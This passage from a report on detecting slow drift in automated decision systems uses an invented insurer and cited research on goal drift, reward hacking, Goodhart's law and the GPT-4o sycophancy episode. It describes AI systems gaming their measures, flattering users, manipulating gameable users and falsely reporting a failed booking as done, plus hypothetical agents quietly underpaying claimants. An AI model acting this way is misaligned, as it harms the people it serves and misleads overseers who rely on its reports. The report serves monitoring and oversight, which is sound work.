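# Measuring slow systemic change in automated decision systems through aggregate monitoring

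## What slow systemic change is and what aggregate monitoring looks at

Automated systems settle insurance claims, set prices, write code and give advice, some of them thousands of times an hour. Slow systemic change is a gradual shift, which nobody decided to make, in what such a system does or in how the people around it are organised. The shift is small from one week to the next but large over months or years, and it affects each decision so little that none looks wrong. Aggregate monitoring looks for it in counts, shares and averages over many decisions. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control over AI systems from public information, likens such monitoring to epidemiological surveillance, in which health authorities track the rate of a disease in a population over time.

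An automated decision system is software that makes or carries out decisions with little or no human action on each one. AI agents, programs in which a language model plans and takes actions with tools, fall under the term when they do this. This definition is close to the one in *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems* (Mökander and Axente, 2021), which also treats such systems as parts of larger arrangements of people, organisations and machines. Official definitions differ in how much human involvement they allow. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which binds federal departments, covers any technology that "either assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers", so the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* includes a tool that only shows an officer a score.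 The definition used by California's privacy regulator, the CPPA, covers only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Under the California test for human involvement, as quoted by the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), the reviewer must know how to interpret the output, review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

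A reviewer can pass that test in January and fail it in December because they have stopped reading the files. The decision has then changed from assisted to automated, even though the software is the same.

### An invented insurer and six terms

Suppose an insurer's AI agents handle 10,000 claims a week. The insurer owes £1,000 on the average claim, or about £10 million a week. The agents refer 12% of claims, or 1,200 a week, to a human claims handler and settle the rest. Managers watch a dashboard showing cost per claim, complaints and customer satisfaction.

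| Term | Meaning | Example at the invented insurer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outcome measure | A number for the results by which people judge a system | Complaints per 1,000 claims |
| Objective | What a system's choices in effect maximise, whether or not anyone wrote it down | Paying each claimant what the policy owes |
| Proxy | A measurable quantity that stands in for the thing actually wanted | A satisfaction score stands in for fair treatment |
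| Indicator | An aggregate number that someone tracks over time because a stated kind of change would move it | The share of claims that agents refer to a human, which would fall if agents kept more decisions to themselves |
| Behavioural trend | A change over time in the mix of actions a system takes | The agents ask for extra documents on more and more claims |
| Structural trend | A change over time in the arrangement of systems and people: who decides, who can intervene, how alike or dependent the systems are | The insurer cuts its team of handlers until nobody has time to overrule an agent |

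The two kinds of trend overlap. A falling referral rate belongs to both, because a referral is an agent's action and also determines who decides the claim.

*AI Social Responsibility as Reachability* (2026) describes a structural trend at a public agency where officers use a score to help them make decisions. Predictive accuracy improves and the predicted probabilities continue to match outcomes, while the officers override the score less and less often. They defer without being coerced, because deferring is faster and becomes the safe choice once supervisors treat the score as standard practice. The agency then moves staff from deliberation to throughput, which makes overriding even harder. The paper presents this as a general pattern and cites earlier studies of public-sector systems as evidence that it is common.

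### Four things that people call drift

"Drift" is the usual word for gradual change in automated systems, and at least four different things go by it.

*Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) uses $x$ for the features of a case and $y$ for the answer a model should predict. Input drift means that the distribution $P(x)$ changes while $P(y \mid x)$, the relation between features and answer, stays the same. The paper's example is a car detector that was trained only on pictures of sunny days and now has to work in rain and snow, although what counts as a car hasn't changed. At the invented insurer, a stormy winter that brings in more roof claims would be input drift.

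Accuracy can fall, typically because $P(y \mid x)$ itself changes, as when a patient builds up resistance to a drug and the old dose no longer has the old effect. A model that learned the old relation is then wrong on cases it used to get right. However, *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023), a survey, calls the connection between a model's error and this kind of change vague and heavily dependent on the type of model. The survey also notes that terminology varies. Input drift is also called "virtual drift" or "data drift", and a change in the relation is called "real drift" or "concept drift". Some authors use "concept drift" only for continuous change of either kind and call an abrupt change a "shift".

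The objective a system pursues in practice can drift away from its stated goal. *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (Pandey, 2026) describes a ranking system that was meant to show people relevant, useful content but, over successive rounds of training, came to favour whatever drew quick clicks. Click rates rose, the accuracy metric held steady and the infrastructure dashboards showed no problems, while the mix of content became more sensational and repetitive and user retention gradually fell. The team took several weeks to notice. Pandey, an independent researcher working alone, does not name the system, so outsiders cannot check the account, but the mechanism is familiar.

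Researchers who test AI agents call a related effect goal drift. Arike and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, define it as an agent's tendency to deviate over time from the goal in its instructions. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, measured it in a simulated stock-trading task where profit and low emissions pull against each other. Their score at step $t$ is

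$$GD_t = 0.5 - 0.5\left(\frac{\text{money in stocks that serve the goal} - \text{money in stocks that work against it}}{\text{total budget}}\right)$$

For an agent that has invested everything, this measure is the share of its money in the wrong stocks, so a portfolio with 80% in the right stocks and 20% in the wrong ones scores 0.2. Over 30 steps of pressure to abandon the profit goal, every model tested except the older GPT-4o-mini stayed at or near zero. Several of the same models did drift when they took over a portfolio and message history from a GPT-4o-mini agent that had already drifted. All of this happens within one simulated run. It shows that researchers can measure a changing objective from actions alone, but it is no evidence about how often deployed systems drift over months.

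Finally, the arrangement of systems and people can change, as with the officers who stopped overriding their score. This report calls such a change in organisations a structural trend. The term is easily confused with "structural drift", which Barboza and colleagues use for a change in the data, where different variables start to cause others, for instance when a new tax begins to affect demand for a product.

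Slow systemic change, as a separate subject, concerns shifting objectives and changing arrangements. Operators (the organisations that run the systems and hold the records) already check routinely for changed inputs and falling accuracy, largely for practical reasons. They can compare this month's inputs with the training data without knowing any correct answers. Accuracy is harder to measure because it requires the true outcomes, but every operator wants to know it, and the remedy for a decline is well established. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) describes retraining on newer data as a central component of machine learning operations. Pandey lists Evidently AI, Arize and WhyLabs among the firms that offer drift detection for conventional models.

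Monitoring is routine, but it still has unsolved problems. The US standards institute NIST gathered the views of more than 250 workshop participants and reviewed 87 papers for *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026). The paper lists detecting drift, setting baselines and tracking performance over long periods among the difficulties. Monitoring is also hard because true outcomes often arrive late or never.

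Neither $P(x)$ nor $P(y \mid x)$ describes what a system does. For that one needs a further quantity, $\pi_t(a \mid x)$, the frequency with which the system takes action $a$ on cases of kind $x$ in week $t$. The overall share of action $a$ is then

$$A_t = \sum_x P_t(x)\,\pi_t(a \mid x).$$

Suppose the insurer's agents refer 10% of motor claims and 20% of home claims, and 80% of claims are motor claims. The overall referral rate is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 20% = 12%. If home claims grow to 40% of the total, the rate rises to 14%, although the agents treat each kind of claim exactly as before. This is a composition effect, and it would be a mistake to read it as a change in the agents' behaviour. The opposite mistake is to check only $P_t(x)$ and miss a change in $\pi_t$.

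### Why reading cases one by one misses it

Suppose the invented insurer's agents come to pay, on average, 1% less than they should. That is £10 on a £1,000 claim. Two competent handlers could easily differ by more than that over the value of a dented door, so a reviewer who opens the file finds nothing to object to, and finds nothing in the next fifty files either. Over 10,000 claims the shortfall is £100,000 a week. The dashboard is of little help, because cost per claim improves and few people complain about £10. (Results can stay good through much larger changes than this one.)

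The fall in referrals from 12% to 9% can't be seen in any single file, because a rate is not a property of any one case. An agent that settles a claim by itself is doing what it did with 88% of claims before the fall. *Signals in the Noise* makes the same point about several of its main target behaviours, which it calls properties of trajectories, not states. Rao and colleagues report a similar concern from researchers on incident reporting, who ask how anyone would log a harm that affects thousands of people when none of them can see it individually.

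A sudden fault is easier to notice and trace than slow drift. If a bad software update made the invented insurer's agents reject every claim from one city, a single file would be enough to show that something had broken, complaints would jump within days, and engineers could look up what they changed that morning. Slow drift has no single date for them to check. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) defines the width of a drift as $w = d_e - d_s$, where $d_s$ is its start and $d_e$ is its end. An abrupt drift has width zero. In a "gradual" drift, the old and new patterns coexist for a while and the new one takes a growing share, as when an operator moves its traffic bit by bit to a new model. In an "incremental" drift, one pattern changes continuously, with no distinct before and after.

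Slow drift in the everyday sense can be gradual or incremental, and the incremental form is harder to detect. *Active learning for data streams* (2023) notes that an abrupt change shows up between two consecutive time steps, whereas incremental change is very difficult to see between neighbouring points. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) adds that slow changes of both forms may stay below detection thresholds for long periods. The benchmark framework tests detectors only on abrupt and gradual drift, so a good score on it is little evidence that a detector can find incremental drift.

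Rules that apply to one change at a time have a similar weakness. Under the Canadian guide, departments should reassess a system after a significant modification, but retraining that does not significantly affect how the system functions is exempt. The exemption is a sensible way to reduce paperwork, but twenty retrainings could each qualify for it and still add up to a different system.

### Fixed and rolling baselines

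Whether slow drift is visible depends on the baseline used for comparison. A fixed baseline is a reference period that stays the same for all later comparisons. A rolling baseline, such as the average of the last four weeks, moves forward with time.

Suppose the invented insurer's referral rate falls by 0.05 percentage points a week, which is five claims. Chance alone moves the weekly count of 1,200 by about 32 claims (one standard deviation, if claims are independent), so nobody will spot the fall from one week to the next. The expected count stays 12.5 claims below the average of the previous four weeks, because that average falls along with the rate. If the baseline is instead fixed from the first weeks, the expected gap grows by five claims every week and reaches 260 after a year, when the agents refer 940 claims a week, or 9.4%.

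Rolling baselines are popular because they adapt to seasons and growth and are well suited to catching sudden faults, but they absorb slow drift. *Signals in the Noise* therefore recommends that operators set their baselines at deployment and track the deviation from there. Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, follows this pattern for groups of cooperating AI agents. The first 20 interactions form the baseline, and a stability index computed over rolling windows of 50 interactions triggers an alarm if it stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row. Rath is right to keep the baseline fixed while the window rolls. The results come entirely from simulation, so they illustrate a design but cannot show how well it works on real systems.

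A fixed baseline becomes outdated as prices and products change. It can also only show change since the starting period, so if the agents were underpaying people from the first day, the comparison will not reveal it.

### Three levels of aggregation

The smallest unit for aggregate monitoring is one operator's system, or its fleet of systems. The operator holds every record and can compute almost any indicator. Most existing guidance is limited to this level. Rao and colleagues cover only a system and the components it directly interacts with, leaving out societal indicators, broader economic trends and the spread of AI models. However, one of their six categories of monitoring covers properties of a system with wide downstream effects.

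The next level up is an ecosystem: all the systems of different operators that act on the same people or in the same market. Some changes at this level would not be visible to any single operator. Help Net Security's *When AI agents interact, risk can emerge without warning* reports on research at the Fraunhofer Institute for Open Communication Systems into how feedback between agents can affect a whole power grid or welfare system even though each agent stays within its limits. Both cases are constructed scenarios. Ecosystem-wide change can also arise more simply, through a shared supplier. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) finds that when an organisation buys a model as a service, drift can begin with the provider, who decides how to serve the model, when to release a new one and when to retire the old one. The organisation using the model neither makes nor observes these decisions. If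 several insurers bought from the same provider, they could all drift together, and each would look normal compared with its competitors.

At the level of society, the question is how many decisions people make and how many machines make, across all sectors. Writers on gradual disempowerment, the idea that people could lose influence over their institutions step by step as machines take over the work, are concerned with trends at this level. No one holds records covering all sectors, so researchers have to rely on surveys, official statistics and whatever operators publish.

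Monitoring starts with choosing indicators and stating what change would move each one. The next step is to collect the data, preferably without anyone having to read every record, and to keep the numbers comparable as cases, products and software change. It makes sense to look for a slow trend only when the numbers are comparable. If there is a trend, the next step is to test whether the objective has changed or the system is pursuing the old objective under new conditions. Comparing operators then shows whether the trend is local. The last steps are to find the cause and decide what to do about it.

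## Why good outcomes can hide a change in what a system optimises

A fixed baseline shows how far a number has moved only if someone chose to track that number. Most operators track outcome measures, such as complaints, satisfaction and accuracy. Many different objectives produce the same values on any short list of outcomes, so the system's objective may have changed even if these measures are the same as a year ago.

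Write $R$ for a system's objective, $\pi_R$ for the behaviour it leads to, and $m_1, \dots, m_k$ for the outcome measures on the dashboard. The managers see

$$M(R) = \big(m_1(\pi_R), \dots, m_k(\pi_R)\big).$$

Flat outcomes over a year mean that $M(R_{\text{start}}) = M(R_{\text{now}})$. Inferring from this that $R_{\text{start}} = R_{\text{now}}$ requires $M$ to be one-to-one, meaning that no two objectives give the same readings. In practice $M$ is never one-to-one, because different objectives can lead to the same behaviour, and even when the behaviour differs, the readings can be the same.

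### Different objectives behind the same behaviour

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) analyses how much can be learned about an objective from data. In reward learning, an algorithm tries to infer the reward function behind examples of behaviour or preferences. A reward function assigns a number to every step, based on the situation, the action and what happens next. The paper models a data source as a function $f$ that takes a reward function and returns the data it would generate. If $f(R_1) = f(R_2)$, no amount of data from that source can distinguish $R_1$ from $R_2$.

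Skalse and colleagues prove that data computed from other data leaves the reward at least as ambiguous as the original data does. They don't discuss dashboards, but the result applies directly to them. An operator computes its dashboard from its decision records, so the dashboard can't identify the system's objective any better than the complete records could. They also prove that even unlimited recordings of a system that acts optimally can't distinguish its reward from a broad family of others that make the same actions optimal. In situations that the system never reaches, the reward can be almost anything.

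Much of this ambiguity is harmless, because a system treats claimants the same way under any two objectives that lead to the same action in every case. The ambiguity becomes a problem when the environment changes. Skalse and colleagues also prove that, for a large class of data sources, the inferred reward is essentially unconstrained wherever an action has different consequences in the new environment than in the old one.

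Suppose, for example, that claimants contest 30% of low offers. Under objective A, a fair offer is worth 1 and a low offer is worth 0, whatever the claimant does. Under objective B, a fair offer is worth 1, but a low offer is worth 3 if the claimant accepts it and −7 if the claimant contests it. The expected value of a low offer under B is 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 7 = 0, so both objectives lead to fair offers every time. If retraining replaced A with B in week 10, the records of decisions and results would stay the same. Then suppose the contest rate falls to 10%, perhaps because a charity that advised claimants has closed. A low offer under B is now worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 7 = 2, more than a fair offer, so the agents start to underpay.

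The theorem requires that rewards depend on what happens after the action, as they do here. It also assumes unlimited data, so its negative conclusion is even stronger for an operator with less. More data from the same environment wouldn't help, but data from several different environments can, and tests that recover a system's objective from its choices use such data.

Trained systems sometimes learn the wrong objective when several fit their training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes systems that keep their skills in a new setting but use them for an unintended goal, even though the feedback in training was correct. In one of the paper's game worlds, an agent gains a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster hits it. Shields protect it but earn nothing. One agent trained on episodes of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always around,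 so "always collect shields" and "collect shields while there are monsters" scored about equally well. In episodes of 200 steps, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone and picked up fewer apples than an agent trained on long episodes. Agents trained on 100 steps did not have this problem, because their training included periods without monsters. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) recounts a similar case, in which an agent rewarded only for collecting a coin learned to go to the end of the level.

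Shah and colleagues attribute a goal to a system if its behaviour is consistent with that goal, and make no claim about what the system represents internally. Their examples prove that a system with the wrong goal can still perform well in training, but are little evidence of how often this happens in deployed systems.

### Different behaviour behind the same dashboard

Suppose 70% of the invented insurer's claimants never contest a low offer, and the agents begin to underpay them, by £1 per claim in the first week and by £1 more each week after that. The agents still pay the other 30% in full. (To keep the sums simple, the agents here settle all 10,000 claims a week and refer none.) By week 50, the insurer is underpaying 7,000 claimants a week by £50 each. That is £350,000 a week, and the total over the 50 weeks is about £8.9 million.

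| Invented insurer | At the start | After 50 weeks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complaints per 1,000 claims | 20 | 20 |
| Average paid per claim | £1,000 | £965 |
| Share of the amount owed that claimants receive, all claims | 100% | 96.5% |
| The same share, claimants likely to contest | 100% | 100% |
| The same share, claimants unlikely to contest | 100% | 95% |

A dashboard normally shows only the top two rows. Complaints are flat because the people who would complain have no reason to. Cost per claim is 3.5% lower. A cheaper repair contract or better fraud checks would have given the same two readings, so managers can't tell from the dashboard whether the system is paying what the policy owes and keeping repair costs down, or paying the least that each claimant will accept.

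The average payment can stay the same while the agents shift money from quiet claimants to persistent ones. If the agents paid the 70% of claimants who are quiet £30 less each and the 30% who are persistent £70 more each, the average payment would change by 0.7 × (−30) + 0.3 × 70 = 0.

The aggregate that exposes the underpayment is the share of the amount owed that the insurer pays, split by how likely claimants are to contest. For a group $g$ it is

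$$S_g = \frac{\sum_{i \in g} \text{paid}_i}{\sum_{i \in g} \text{owed}_i}.$$

The overall share of 96.5% also shows a shortfall, but a stricter reading of the policy could explain it. When the agents save money only on people who won't object, they are probably no longer trying to pay what is owed.

To compute this share, the insurer needs the amount owed and the likelihood that the claimant will contest, and it can't get either from the agents. The amount owed has to come from an independent valuation, for instance by human handlers who price a random sample of claims without seeing the offers. The insurer has to estimate the likelihood of contesting from facts known when the claim arrives, using a formula that stays fixed from the baseline period. It shouldn't group people by whether they actually contested, because the size of the offer affects that.

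The sample doesn't have to be large. If handlers' valuations scatter around the agents' payments with a standard deviation of £150, and each group has 400 claims, the standard error of the difference between the groups is about £11. The £50 gap in week 50 would be clear at that sample size, though the £10 gap in week 10 would still look like noise.

### Unmeasured qualities and Goodhart's law

The agents in this example exploit something that nobody measured. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, prove that this is what to expect under fairly general assumptions. In their model, good work has $N$ dimensions of quality, the evaluation covers only $K$ of them, and the agent divides a limited budget of effort among all $N$. The weight that the agent in effect gives to dimension $i$ is

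$$\tilde{w}_i = \begin{cases} \lambda r_i + (1-\lambda)\,w_i & \text{if the evaluation covers } i,\\ (1-\lambda)\,w_i & \text{if it does not.} \end{cases}$$

Here $w_i$ is the dimension's true value, $r_i$ is its weight in the evaluation, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is how strongly the evaluation drives behaviour. With $\lambda = 0.4$, correct payment of claimants who never complain keeps only 60% of its proper weight. Wang and Huang build on a model by the economists Holmström and Milgrom, who showed in 1991 that employees shift effort towards the tasks an employer can measure.

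The formula describes a steady state, so it yields a slow change only if coverage shrinks over time. Wang and Huang argue that coverage does shrink as operators give agents more tools, because tools interact. With $T$ tools they assume at least $T + \alpha T(T-1)/2$ dimensions of quality, where $\alpha$ is the fraction of pairs that interact in a way that matters. If half the pairs do and the operator maintains one check per tool, the checks cover 57% of the 7 dimensions that come with four tools, but only 17% of the 115 that come with twenty. The model assumes this growth in dimensions and nobody has measured it, but the direction seems right. An operator who adds a tool and a check for it every month could end up checking a smaller share of quality without noticing.

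A proxy can also be reliable for a long time before it goes wrong. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a content feed whose designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Overall value is the sum of the four. Limited attention forces trade-offs, so the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. The designers tell the system to maximise the first two, which are easier to measure.

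In one example, revenue and engagement start at 1 each and the other two attributes at 7 each, which makes the overall value 16 and the proxy 2. As the system shifts attention towards revenue and engagement, overall value climbs to 20, when all four attributes reach 5, and then falls. If zero is the lowest possible value for each attribute, the process ends with revenue and engagement at about 7.1 each and the other two at zero, for an overall value of 14.1. The proxy rises throughout, from 2 to 10 to 14.1. An auditor who checked before the peak would have correctly reported that the proxy and overall value were rising together. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if such a process settles, every attribute the proxy leaves out ends at its minimum.

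Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues make a similar argument about whole economies in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). GDP could grow quickly, and the economy would be thriving by traditional statistics, even as more activity went to running AI systems and less to meeting human needs. The argument is about a possible future and rests on reasoning about incentives.

The general name for a proxy that fails under pressure is Goodhart's law. As *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts, Goodhart observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once people used them for control, and Strathern later gave the law its familiar form: a measure that becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) lists the four variants that Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish. All of them could affect the invented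 insurer's satisfaction score:

- **Regressional:** the insurer picks the settlement style with the highest score, and part of that score was luck.
- **Extremal:** satisfaction tracks fair treatment over the usual range of scores but not at the very top, where charm takes over.
- **Causal:** a friendlier closing message raises the score and has no effect on what anyone receives.
- **Adversarial:** the agents learn to request ratings only from claimants who were paid quickly.

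How much damage optimisation does depends on how much the proxy and the goal can differ in extreme cases. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes a mathematical result in which, as the tail of this discrepancy gets heavier, the correlation between proxy and goal first shrinks towards zero, making further optimisation useless, and then turns negative, making it harmful. Weak optimisation can still be worthwhile. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that a suitable proxy can bring a real improvement if the system's capabilities are constrained enough. Operators will find it hard to know in advance which case they are in, because ordinary data contain few extreme discrepancies.

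An operator who can measure the real goal, at least on a sample, can watch for the separation. *Better Call Reward* (2026), on training language models for legal reasoning, uses two statistics. One is the correlation between proxy and true reward over a rolling window, which should stay near 1. That suits sudden failures better than slow ones, because a correlation ignores levels: if every payment in the window is £50 too low, it doesn't move at all. The other statistic, the regret gap, compares both quantities with their starting values:

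$$RG_t = \big[\bar r_{\text{proxy}}(t) - \bar r_{\text{proxy}}(0)\big] - \alpha\,\big[\bar r_{\text{true}}(t) - \bar r_{\text{true}}(0)\big].$$

The constant $\alpha$ comes from an early phase in which the proxy and the true measure presumably still move together. If $\alpha$ is 1, the proxy has risen by 3 points and the true measure has fallen by 2, the gap is 5 points. The gap is measured from a fixed baseline, so it can show slow drift.

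### People who come to suit the system

A system can also improve its results by changing the people it deals with. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) coined the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change in an algorithm's inputs that the algorithm itself causes. For example, a news recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks can score higher because its predictions improve, or because users who are hard to predict leave and the rest develop narrower tastes. An observer can't tell from the accuracy figure which of these happened.

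Krueger and colleagues simulated a recommender that could change its users, and trained it with and without population-based training, using the same performance measure. Population-based training runs many copies of a system side by side and at intervals replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. With it, accuracy rose faster, but the mix of users and their interests also shifted faster, and interests moved further overall. At accuracies above 60%, it produced more shift than ordinary training did for the same accuracy, while at low accuracies it produced less. The simulation shows that a change in training method, with the metric untouched, can alter how much a system relies on changing its users. It can't show that real recommenders change people because, as Krueger and colleagues stress, user drift was built in.

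This complicates the usual remedy for drift, retraining on recent data. If the system itself has moved $P(x)$, retraining accommodates the change.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) measured the gap between engagement and what users originally wanted. Using simulated users, it compared a short-sighted recommender, which tries to satisfy current tastes, with one that learns to maximise engagement over the long run. The long-run recommender scored higher on engagement, at 7.49 against 5.71. Measured by users' initial preferences, the same choices scored lower, at −0.08 against 1.99. Adding a penalty for shifting preferences reduced the long-run recommender's engagement to 5.28 and raised its score on initial preferences to 6.21.

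Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that initial preferences are a crude yardstick, since people also change their minds for good reasons. They also chose a setting in which a long-run recommender would benefit from manipulating users. The comparison is still a useful model for monitoring, because ranking the two recommenders by engagement alone puts them in the wrong order, and using a fixed baseline for the users as well as the system reverses that order.

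Something similar could happen at the invented insurer if contesting an offer took four months. Claimants would learn that contesting isn't worth the trouble, and complaints would go down. The insurer's agents would then be in the scenario with a 10% contest rate, in which objective B favours low offers.

### Late outcomes, small groups and feedback as a training signal

Outcomes can look best just before they collapse. In another game world from Shah and colleagues, an agent earns reward by chopping down trees, which grow back faster when more of them are standing. The agent kept learning, and its reward per step rose as it got better at chopping. Reward then peaked, fell, and stayed near zero for a long time because the agent had cut down every tree in most copies of the world. At the peak, every measure based on reward so far would have been excellent, but a count of the remaining trees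 would have revealed the problem.

Some decisions prevent anyone from observing their outcomes, a problem that Raji, Liu and colleagues (2026) discuss as "selective labels" in *Bridging Predictions and Interventions*. If a judge detains a defendant, nobody finds out whether that person would have come to court. At the invented insurer, when a claimant accepts a low offer, the file closes and nobody orders the valuation that would have shown the shortfall. The insurer gets its most reliable information about fair value from disputes, so it learns least about the claimants it underpays.

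An average can also conceal serious harm to a few people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In one set of conversations, the model played a therapist, and users told it about an urge to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. Some users were "gameable", meaning they rewarded encouragement, and their background descriptions hinted that they were gullible or dependent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them from these hints and encourage them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. A random sample of 100 of these conversations has a 13% chance of including no gameable users. The trained models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what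 they want to hear) and toxicity.

The ratings in this experiment were also the training signal. In another scenario, the model tried to book a trip for a user and the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned it, so the model learned to report that the booking had gone through. These false reports directly raised satisfaction. When an operator trains on a measure, a rise in that measure is evidence that the training works, but it is evidence of very little else. Mixing safety data into the training reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly but improved the models' results on safety tests.

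Williams and colleagues used other language models to simulate the users, and they concede that the simulated feedback doesn't represent real users in every setting. Their argument requires only that a small minority of real users behave this way, which is plausible. Real people have also given higher approval ratings to conversations in which an AI assistant disempowered them.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

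The best-documented case from a deployed product is an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, the model's memory of earlier conversations and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it individually. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that the ratings probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. In Wang and Huang's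 formula, the new signal raised $r_i$ for pleasing the user, while the worth of pleasing the user did not change.

Before the launch, the model's results on offline evaluations, which use stored sets of test questions, were generally positive, including on those that tested behaviour. The company also ran an A/B test, which gave a small number of users the new version and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. The users who had the new version seemed to like it. None of the tests required before deployment tracked sycophancy.

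The only warning came from internal experts, who talk to each new model in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Some reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though none named sycophancy as the problem and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI chose to trust the positive numbers over these impressions, which it now says was the wrong decision.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage and internal signals had shown that the model wasn't behaving as intended. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first public statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions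 with ChatGPT change over time. It also said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

Afterwards OpenAI promised several changes:

- It would treat problems of behaviour, such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good and the evidence is only qualitative.
- It would add sycophancy tests to the deployment process and improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests in general.
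- It would give more weight to spot checks by people, and in some cases let volunteers try a model before release.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

This is the company's own account, and parts of it are tentative, such as the statement that each change "may have played a part". Outsiders can't check how much weight the new reward signal had. The behaviour also changed within days, so people could compare the new model with the one they had used the week before. The episode is therefore good evidence that a system can pass checks on its outcomes after its objective has shifted, but weaker evidence about slow drift. If the same shift had come in twenty small updates over a year, each A/B test would have used the previous update as its baseline, and a rolling baseline like this hides slow drift.

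### The case for judging by outcomes

An operations manager might argue that outcomes are what matter. If claimants get the right money promptly, it makes no difference to them how often agents refer a case. Process measures also change for harmless reasons. The invented insurer's referral rate could fall from 12% to 9% because the agents have learned to read a form that used to confuse them. A team that investigates every such change will waste a lot of time and may block improvements.

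Raji and colleagues strongly support this view, citing the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns hospitals about patients who may be developing a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its developers reported a score of over 0.80 on a common measure of predictive accuracy, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When outside researchers tested it, it missed 67% of the patients with sepsis and raised too many false alarms. Hospitals that had relied on the reported score would have been badly misled. Raji and colleagues want evaluators to ask whether a system improves decisions and outcomes, not only how well it predicts.

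The manager is right that outcomes are what matter. The £350,000 a week that the invented insurer withholds is a bad outcome because it leaves people short of money, whatever has happened to the mix of actions. But that argument applies to all outcomes, including those that arrive late or never, and a dashboard has only a handful that are quick and easy to collect. An operator can rely on outcomes and needs little else if the important ones can be measured in time and for everyone affected, but few operators are in that position.

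Outcome measures catch many problems. If the agents underpaid the 30% who contest low offers, complaints would jump within weeks. Outcomes also reveal failures nobody anticipated, because customers can complain about anything, while an indicator responds only to certain kinds of change. The signals that came in after GPT-4o's release exposed in two days what the planned tests had missed.

Measures of behaviour cover some of the cases in which the people affected can't see the harm or won't report it. They often change earlier than outcomes, since a system has to act differently before its results can change. But they can't establish on their own that anything is wrong. Skalse and colleagues give a formal reason to use both outcome and behavioural measures. If each of two data sources can distinguish some objectives that the other can't, combining them leaves strictly less ambiguity than using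 either alone. Complaints and the split payment share are such a pair. Behavioural measures can be simple. Raji and colleagues point out that even the average rate at which each group receives an intervention can yield new insights for policy.

When a behavioural indicator moves while the measured outcomes stay flat, it makes sense to measure the outcome that is missing. If the referral rate has fallen to 9%, for example, handlers can decide afresh a random sample of the kinds of claim that agents used to refer and now settle themselves. The fall was harmless if the handlers reach the same amounts, but if the agents' amounts are consistently lower, the insurer should add that difference to its dashboard.

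## Choosing which behaviours and structures to track

An operator's records hold far more countable things than anyone can watch, and most of them will move over a year for reasons that don't matter. A team that picks numbers because they are easy to compute ends up with a crowded dashboard and no idea what a movement on it means. It is better to start from a change that someone fears and work forwards to the number that would show it:

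1. Write the feared change down as a sentence about who would do what differently, and on which cases. "The agents become less fair" is too vague.
2. Work out which entries in the records would change before any outcome measure does.
3. List the innocent explanations that would change the same entries.
4. Choose a number, or more often a pair of numbers, that the feared change and the innocent explanations would affect differently. Write down the expected direction before looking at the data, because people can explain almost any movement afterwards.

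Industries with major hazards have a comparable procedure in *Developing process safety indicators* (2006), a six-stage guide from Britain's Health and Safety Executive. The guide introduced "dual assurance", in which each critical safety control gets a leading indicator, which gives feedback before an accident, and a lagging indicator, which records incidents. For an automated decision system, behavioural and structural indicators are the leading indicators, and outcome measures are the lagging ones.

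### Two worked examples

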